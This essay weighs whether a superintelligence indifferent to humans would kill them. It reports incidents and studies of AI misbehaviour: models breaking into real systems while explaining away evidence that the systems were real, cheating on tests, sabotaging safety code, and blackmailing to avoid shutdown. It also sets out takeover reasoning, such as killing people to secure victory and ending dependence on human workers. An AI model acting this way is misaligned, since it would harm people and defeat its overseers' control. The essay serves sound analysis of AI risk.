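Christiano's reply assumes that a system with slight concern for people would give up a tiny share of its resources. But a tiny share of the reachable universe is still enormous. Roughly three galaxies move out of reach each year, so a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars.

A hypothetical system that values each galaxy at 1 and human survival at 0.01 would keep people alive if it lost nothing by doing so. But if sparing them meant a month's delay, it would lose 0.25, so it wouldn't wait. Suppose a second system also values human survival at 0.01, but values galaxies at the natural logarithm of their number, so each extra galaxy is worth less than the one before. If the delay loses it one part in 60 billion of the galaxies, the loss in value is only about 0.00000000002, so it spares people.

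Both systems follow the sparing rule and assign the same value to human survival, but they differ in how much they value the last galaxy. People rarely pursue one thing without limit. Most would think it monstrous for a billionaire to kill someone for an extra dollar, however many dollars the billionaire wanted. A system with this attitude would accept a small loss to spare people, even if that loss amounted to billions of stars. A system that cared only about how much of the universe it could fill with a favourite product would spare people only if it valued them more than the product it could make from those stars.

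We can't tell whether an AI would spare anyone just from knowing that it cares slightly about people. We would also need to know how much it values sparing them compared with the best other use of the resources it would give up to do so.

### When slight concern is not enough

An impatient system would lose much more from a month's delay. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, it loses about 0.4% of everything it hopes to gain, which is millions of times more than the loss from receding galaxies. Even at a discount rate of one part in 80 million a year, it would lose about a billionth, enough to outweigh the faintest concern Christiano had in mind. But impatience also weakens the incentive to seize power, and Greenblatt adds that impatient systems would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

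Competition between AI systems has a similar effect. Christiano thought it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two systems are racing to claim the same resources. If both pause for a month to spare people, together they lose almost nothing, but if only one pauses, it might lose half of everything to its rival. Each could care enough about people to accept the shared loss, but not nearly enough to accept the individual one. They could agree to wait, if each could check that the other was complying. But if neither cared enough to bring up people's survival, they might also agree to divide the universe between them and leave people out of the deal. Soares doesn't expect a long fight over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

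A system might also never act on so small a concern. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on small, easy priorities unrelated to their main work. A company may sincerely prefer not to disturb a rare beetle on a building site, but assign nobody to look for it. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely in an AI, because an AI might be better than people at attending to small details while running a vast industrial project.

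Slight concern may be least likely to save people before the AI has won. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of a successful takeover from 98% to 99%. That extra percentage point is worth 1% of everything the AI hopes to gain. If it values people's survival at only a billionth of that total, the extra chance of winning matters ten million times more to it. Only an AI that cared a great deal about people would then hold back. But killing people could also provoke a stronger response or deprive the AI of human allies it still needed, so it wouldn't always be the best strategy.

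This danger is greatest from an AI that is only just strong enough to win. It might have to threaten people, and carry out the threats, to make them back down, or it might be unable to keep them harmless without killing them. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage would gain almost nothing by killing people to secure its victory. If it had even a little of the right kind of concern, people might be safer with it than with a weaker AI that cared about them just as much.

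## Do present AI systems look indifferent, hostile or caring?

An AI will have the right kind of concern for people only if something in how it is made produces that concern. When Yudkowsky and Bostrom first described an indifferent superintelligence, nobody had built a capable AI by training it on human writing. Companies now routinely train language models to predict an enormous amount of text that people wrote, and then train them to be helpful and considerate. How these models behave doesn't affect the argument's first premise, that a superintelligence *could* give people no weight, but it might affect how likely that is.

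Behaviour is only indirect evidence about goals, though. A model that ignores somebody's interests might give them no weight, might give them some weight but less than finishing its task, or might have misinterpreted the situation. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these explanations by changing the information they give the model and running it again.

### Disregard without malice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that the company's Claude models should not have taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server, and reached data that the owners had put behind a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the effects minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping"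 (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job that day in July was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached detectives. Nothing suggests hostility toward the victim's family. The model seems to have filled in the form without regard for its purpose.

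Other incidents were more serious. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic studied three of the cases in depth by rerunning the models from points partway through and changing the evidence they saw.

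| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Carried on in reruns unless the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Stopped when it realised, but carried on in most reruns |
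| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company, copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise; attacked less often in reruns that hinted otherwise |

An indifferent system that wanted only to finish the exercise would have had no reason of its own to stop on learning that the target was real. But all three models sometimes stopped, or attacked less often, when the evidence of this was strong enough. That looks more like weak concern, which the models could argue themselves out of, than no concern. They could also have learned a rule against attacking real companies, without any concern for the people who work there. The reruns don't show which explanation is right.

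Mythos 5 was particularly good at explaining away signs that it was acting on a real system. During the incident it kept writing that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies the same outputs without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", and calls the willingness to risk harm to complete a task "recklessness".

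In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it's hard to know how worrying the figures are.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

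In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. This is reassuring, but the incidents also support the anthill argument, because the models did real damage while pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with the people they harmed. The models differ from the superintelligence in that argument because somebody else gave them their goal, and it ended with the exercise.

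### How often do models cheat?

Incidents reveal little about how common this disregard is. Tests for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the job properly, give a better idea. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

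The table gives eight of the rates, including those that the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported for Claude and Grok.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
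| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary so widely, even between models from one company, that cheating can't be a fixed property of language models. Developers can evidently reduce it a great deal. But an agent that cheated at the lowest rate in the table would still cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks as tempting as these.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's ranking, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of roughly 30% on a different benchmark, compared with roughly 10% for Fable 5.2. All five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI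 hadn't prompted any of them to cheat, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

Outside the laboratory, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated about 3% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the percentages don't show how often agents misbehave. The complaints suggest that users mostly encounter agents that do too much, rather than agents that want to hurt them.

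Whether a model follows the rules can also depend on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

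Part of the explanation is probably that the second group had learned a trick the first group hadn't thought of, since most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". But 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. They seem to have also picked up an attitude towards cheating. An optimiser with a fixed goal would have little use for such an attitude, so these agents are more like employees in a badly run office than like the superintelligence in the argument.

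### Models that voice hatred

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* complicate a claim usually made by people who use the anthill argument, that hostile machines are science fiction because a machine has no reason to hate anyone. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples in which an assistant provided code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The examples didn't mention violence, politics or AI.

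According to Nature Asia's summary of the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues found the effect in several models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

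When the user in the study's examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code did not produce the same broad change. The model therefore seems to have learned less from the code than from the kind of character who would slip it to an unsuspecting user. Such characters are common in human writing and tend to be bad in other ways too, which helps to explain why the change was broad.

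Hubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found the same pattern in more realistic conditions. They taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic, rewarding it when it passed the tests. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. In about 12% of runs, it tried to sabotage safety research code. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75–90% lower. This is strong evidence that the effect of training depends on what an act means in context as well as on the act itself.

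Another explanation is that behaving badly in general is simpler to learn than behaving badly on one task. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes experiments in which the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was harder to dislodge. The two explanations are compatible, since a character from human writing could make the general solution easy to find. Neither accounts for all the variation in misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions will bring it out.

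Even the retrained GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to about four questions in five. A model set on harming people might do this to avoid suspicion, but the pattern fits better with a model slipping in and out of a role. A model playing a hostile role can still be dangerous if it has real power. This explanation also weakens the usual reason for dismissing hostile machines, because a system that learns from human writing learns what malice looks like too.

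Blackmail by earlier Claude models is harder to classify. The Jerusalem Post reports that in tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios. The scenarios put it in a simulated company where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, it read emails suggesting that it would be shut down, then threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

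The blackmail looks like instrumental convergence, since it was a means of staying in operation. But Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right, the model was imitating a familiar story, and training it on different stories should change its behaviour even though staying switched on would be just as useful.

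### Can developers train a model to care?

Models know a lot about what people value. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about harming people to speed up research, it gave moral reasons, and today's models are far more capable. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made this knowledge part of a case for optimism in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They define a language agent as a program that is built around a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences.

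They argue that such agents avoid several familiar dangers. A developer can state a goal in words instead of designing a reward for it. Someone can ask for healthy tomatoes, and the agent will know that putting a bucket over its own head won't make the tomatoes healthier. The agent is also less likely to learn the wrong goal, because its goal doesn't have to come from training. People can also read the agent's plans.

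The second and third of these claims have become less convincing than the first. Companies now train their agents extensively with rewards for completing tasks, which can reintroduce accidental goals. Readable plans help only if they reflect what determines the agent's behavior. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

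Anthropic has tried to train care directly. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a document it uses in training that describes the values it wants Claude to have. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier version relied on explicit principles and guardrails, while this one puts more weight on judging each situation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic gave the example of showing care for someone by telling them something hard to hear without being harsh.

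Training like this is useful only if it works in situations the training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude why*, a post from May 2026, Anthropic compared several approaches, using blackmail scenarios like the ones that had caught out Opus 4:

- Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits.
- Training on conversations in which the model gave people advice about difficult ethical problems worked as well on the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data.
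- Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of this material resembled the test.

The first result is a reason for caution when judging a model by its test scores. The third is the best evidence so far that developers can teach a model something more general than the right answers to a test. It also supports Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, because stories changed the model's behaviour without changing what it could gain from blackmail. Anthropic says the advice conversations worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

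The improvement also lasted. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic gave small models different starting material and then trained them further with rewards, and those that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. But the rewarded tasks were mostly about harmlessness, so this was an easier test than months of rewards for finishing hard technical work would be.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the documents a model is trained on first can determine what it learns from later training. They trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models learned different values from the same examples. Developers could use such documents to shape a model's values, but the finding also means that good behaviour in the training examples doesn't determine which values a model learns from them.

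Other results are less encouraging. Hubinger and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training using ordinary chats. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. After Anthropic reported progress on the blackmail tests, researchers writing on its Alignment Science blog described new cases in which models altered records, hid a change to some code, or steered a human coworker. Some of these models acted on motives of their own, such as protecting another model.

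### Would good behaviour survive a large gain in ability?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that we can infer "fairly little" about a much smarter AI from the humane behaviour of today's systems. They also doubt that an AI's kind preferences would survive once it began to reflect on itself and modify its own mind.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of learning to look for the coin, but nobody could have seen the difference by watching it on those levels. A model that cares about people and one that cares about approval could be just as hard to tell apart, as long as helping people is the best way to win approval.

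Researchers can change a model's environment to test what it has learned to pursue, but a sufficiently capable model may notice that they have. peralice measured how often two Claude models took a shortcut on a task designed to tempt them, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, from 57% to 53%, but cut the rate of its successor, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, low cheating rates on tests will become weaker evidence of how models behave elsewhere as the models improve.

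Even a model that never pretended could behave well only because it has never had enough to gain from behaving badly. Suppose a system values avoiding serious harm to someone at 5, and the most it can gain by causing that harm in any present test is 1. It will pass every present test, but if it later finds a plan that gains it 1,000, it will cause the harm.

But plans with enormous gains would usually hurt more people too. If the system gives the harm to each victim a weight of 5, killing eight billion people has a weight of 40 billion, far more than a gain of 1,000. Whether present behaviour carries over to such plans therefore depends on how a model's concern grows with the number of people at stake. Few current tests involve more than a handful of people.

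Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that training often generalises better than an argument from possibilities suggests. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that, of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on all other data than keep working. If counting possibilities were a good guide, neural networks would hardly ever work on new examples, yet they do. The constitution experiment is a small example of such generalisation, with values instead of facts. This reply only partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because the new examples on which networks succeed are usually fairly similar to the old ones, and a superintelligence's options might not be.

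Another reply is that developers can approach superintelligence gradually, testing each model and using what they learn to train the next, so that each step is much smaller than a jump straight from today's models. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, and more alignment training reduced it further. But its tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the Mythos 5 incident. The steps also have to be small enough for a mistake to be survivable. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often.

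If Claude's kindness isn't evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, the break-ins aren't either. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on the break-ins, since they base their prediction on how training works. But recent incidents then support that prediction much less than they seem to.

Present AI models don't closely resemble a mind whose goals have nothing to do with people. They learn human ideas of both kindness and malice, and fairly small changes in training can bring out either. This suggests that a superintelligence trained in a similar way is less likely to be strictly indifferent, and more likely to become hostile or to care about people in a distorted way, than the anthill comparison implies. The evidence is much weaker for a system trained mostly by rewarding results, because the influence of human writing might fade. Even among today's models, the most serious harm came from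 systems that focused so narrowly on finishing a task that they explained away the people involved.

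## Does the need to survive restrain human enemies, and would it restrain an AI?

The need to survive doesn't restrain all hostile people, and an AI would have needs of its own, so it is too simple to say that such needs restrain people but not an AI. According to the argument's fourth premise, even hostile people have a reason not to ruin the planet, because they have to live on it. An AI seems to lack this reason because it needs neither air nor food.

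### Who would press the button?

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagined a future in which anyone on Earth could press a button that destroys humanity, and asked who would press it on purpose. That person would have to be omnicidal, wanting every other human dead, and also suicidal, since they would die too. This rules out nearly all states and most terrorists. Al-Qaeda and the government of North Korea want to change humanity, not end it. Suicide bombers usually die for a group they expect to survive. Torres added in *Who would destroy the world?*, an article from the same year, that the Irish Republican Army could hardly reclaim Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

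Torres sorts the possible culprits into five types.

| Type | Example | Would the need to survive hold them back? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue states | North Korea | Usually, because they want to keep or gain territory |
| Religious terrorists | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Not always, because some care more about an afterlife |
| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, who took hostages at a television company in 2010 | Not if they think nature would be better off without people |
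| Idiosyncratic actors | The Columbine school killers | Not if they mean to die in the attack |
| Superintelligence | A system that makes paperclips | Not in the way it holds people back |

Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to kill everyone and to die. Aum Shinrikyo expected a third world war, but thought its own members would survive it. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group, killed themselves in 1997 because they believed a spacecraft would collect them, and they did not attack anyone else. Torres considers superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival, but also finds people with private grievances especially worrying because there may be so many of them. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed a button that killed everyone. That is a guess about two teenagers who attacked one school, but some murderers clearly plan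 to die with their victims.

Such people might also have goals other than extinction. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, lists three: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, and starting an apocalyptic war. Anyone with one of these goals can plan to survive.

### Why enemies cooperate over nuclear weapons

People who depend on the Earth's farmland have a reason not to destroy it, even if nobody threatens them. Deterrence adds a second reason by threatening harm that the other side wants to avoid. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the theory of deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the interests of two enemies are completely opposed only in a war of extermination. In any other conflict, some outcomes are worse than others for both sides, so even enemies have something to bargain about.

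Nuclear deterrence depends on both sides wanting to survive. If each side can still destroy the other after being attacked, starting a war amounts to suicide. But a threat of retaliation works only if the enemy believes it, and it is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the side that made it. The enemy also has to believe that it will be safe if it complies, since otherwise it has nothing to lose by attacking. And it has to care about the consequences. Schelling noted that threats often fail to control "madmen, like small children".

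Enemies don't need to trust each other to be restrained by the need to survive. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) recalled that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. He compared a nuclear standoff to an exchange of hostages, with each side's civilians at the mercy of the other.

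The arrangement becomes dangerous when one side can gain by attacking first. Suppose a country would lose 60 million people if its enemy struck first, 20 million if it struck first itself, and nobody if neither did. Its leaders would lose fewer people on average by attacking if they thought an enemy strike was more than one-third likely. If the enemy hid its missiles in submarines, the country might still lose 55 million people after striking first. Its leaders would then do better to wait unless they thought an enemy strike was more than about 92% likely. This is why Schelling wanted rivals to protect each other's ability to retaliate, and thought that some kinds of arms control might require more weapons.

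No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits the theory. But with only one history to go on, we can't tell how much of the peace was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

### Groups that wanted the world to end

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman looked for people whom the need to survive would not restrain. They asked whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, and found three sets of beliefs that might lead a group to try.

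Some people believe that a corrupt world has to be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Aum Shinrikyo held a version of this belief. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes, before it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands.

Another is an extreme form of environmentalism. In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said that he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people.

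The third is a branch of utilitarian ethics that aims only to reduce suffering. Taken to its limit, it could recommend ending all life, an objection the philosopher R. N. Smart raised in 1958. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

Their best illustration of premise 4 is RISE, a radical environmental group that two college students founded in Chicago in the early 1970s. RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so its members had a reason to avoid any weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable. But a disease that spared only them would have left the planet habitable and killed practically everyone else. The need to survive limited the group's choice of weapon much more than the number of people it was prepared to kill.

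Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three pathways from terrorism to catastrophe.

| Pathway | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Terrorists engineer a disease, or trick nuclear states into a war | They need extraordinary skill, or leaders who react as they hope |
| Existential spoiler | Terrorists sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid | An asteroid has to be on its way already |
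| Systemic harm | An attack distracts governments from a greater danger | A long chain of other events has to follow |

They think engineered organisms are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let terrorists threaten humanity directly, because organisms copy themselves and spread. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear bombs of their own, so they would have to exploit a state's arsenal, for instance by feeding false signals to its early-warning system or by staging an attack and planting evidence against a rival state. Systemic harm doesn't require anyone to want extinction. In one example, a government hurriedly removes the safeguards from a superintelligence so that it can hunt down a terrorist group, and the superintelligence becomes a greater threat than the group.

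They conclude that the likelihood of terrorism causing harm on this scale is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They call their comparison of the pathways preliminary, but there is independent reason to think that extinction would be very hard to cause. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a small team that looked for ways an AI might kill everyone, and described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). A disease that killed 99.99% of the people it could reach would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but that the attacker would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

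The 2023 estimate depends more on ability than on motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. They are unlikely to succeed alone, and anyone who needs accomplices has to find several people with the same rare wish. An AI that supplied missing expertise would weaken both protections, because a loner would need fewer accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves say that AI might lower the barriers considerably.

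Suppose 100 people want everyone dead, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining the means in a given decade. The chance that at least one of them does is about one in 10,000. If better tools make each of them a hundred times more likely to succeed, that chance rises to about one in 100, even if nobody becomes more hostile. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so their conclusion is probably too reassuring now. By how much depends on how far expert advice can replace laboratories, materials and practice, which an AI can't simply provide.

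### Disasters that nobody wants

A wish to survive does not prevent mistakes. Torres imagines a world of ten billion people where only 500 have a doomsday button, and each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that none of them does so is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so disaster is almost certain within ten years. This result depends heavily on the assumed error rate, but even a 0.01% chance per person would mean about a 5% risk of disaster each decade.

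Mistakes of this kind have happened in careful institutions. Torres mentions a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control that accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a strain of bird flu that had killed hundreds of people. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Everyone involved wanted to live, but what happened next depended on Petrov's judgment.

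People can also misjudge a risk they take deliberately. Torres describes a state that hopes to gain power by using nuclear missiles. It would have to guess how many it could fire without causing a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. If it guessed too high, it could destroy itself and others despite wanting to survive.

Even leaders who understand the danger may decide that waiting is worse. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states fight mainly because they have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* uses his work to argue that this lack of trust in particular creates a significant risk that a state will attack a rival that is about to build a superintelligence. The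 state might prefer a terrible war now if it expected to be helpless later.

Premise 4 therefore fairly describes most people who might deliberately cause extinction and understand what they are doing. It does not cover people who want to die, are mistaken, or expect to be among the survivors.

### What an AI would need

An AI can do without farmland, but it needs electricity, computer chips, and someone to make repairs. The research group AI Impacts made this point in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), responding to Yudkowsky's remark that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. If that happened today, the AI would lose too, because nobody would run the power stations or replace its graphics processors, which last only about five to seven years. Making new ones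 requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

A very capable AI might work all this out for itself. But AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be sure without trying, and that people would notice it practising semiconductor manufacturing more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or force the right people to help until it had learned their skills. But it would then have to control specialists scattered across the world, which is harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

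A commenter reasonably objected that the piece lists obstacles without seriously trying to solve them, which an AI in that position would do. An AI could, for example, stockpile chips or make old ones last longer by running fewer copies of itself. These measures wouldn't keep it going forever, but they would give it more time to learn.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that could do it, help from people who could be persuaded to keep its secret, and the ability to carry on without people. The first isn't necessary in the anthill argument, where people die without anyone aiming at extinction. The last is harder to avoid. However, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had permanently escaped human control could keep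 people alive for as long as it needed them, then kill them.

Dependence restrains an AI only if it cares about the distant future. AI Impacts acknowledges this, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. Most people value staying alive for its own sake, whereas an AI might value its survival only as a means of achieving its goal. Such an AI would have much less to lose from a reckless plan if it expected its developers to replace it next month with a system that had other goals.

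### When could AI do without people?

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, proposed a precise test for when this dependence would end. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build and repair power stations. It would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from its own factories, and rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

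Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gave a less than 10% chance that it would happen within 20 years, a median estimate of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. He bases this partly on robots that deliver lunches on pavements. They already worked well when he saw them on a university campus six years earlier, and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but they still aren't common.

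Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the larger problem is their minds, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies hold them back too. A human hand is full of sensors, heals when cut, and works for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use.

Lee also thinks it might take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of the industry's unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could recover the rest by experiment. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do.

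Cotra suggests that companies may be making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. A robot that worked day and night would put in about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so 10 million robots could do the work of 40 million people. Cotra guesses that AI systems currently depend on the work of tens of millions of people, which makes Cotra's ten years look possible. But this assumes that the robots work as well as people and never wear out, and Lee doubts both.

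The same guess implies that an AI's dependence on workers would protect few people, since even 80 million workers would be only 1% of humanity. The AI would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the people who fed and looked after them, but no similar reason to spare everyone else. Its position would be much like that of RISE, which needed a habitable Earth and a small group of survivors. Killing billions would still be risky for the AI. Lee points out that the necessary workers are spread across the world, at a particular mine in Chile for instance, and the collapse of the economy around them might stop the chips from arriving.

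The danger also grows before an AI stops depending on people. Lee expects that, a decade or more before robots could do everything, an AI could run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces. He thinks this would still take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands or even hundreds, few enough for an AI to rely on people it had threatened or who had changed sides. She would like someone to track how many people AI systems need.

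### Could people deter an AI or bargain with it?

As long as an AI depends on people, or people can still damage it, both sides have something to lose. Goldstein analyses this situation with Fearon's model of war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both, so it seems they should make a deal.

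Goldstein argues that such deals would be unusually fragile between people and AI, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought a war like this, and test scores are a poor guide to military strength. If people and the AI each think they have an 80% chance of winning, each expects 0.64 from fighting, and no division can give both that much.

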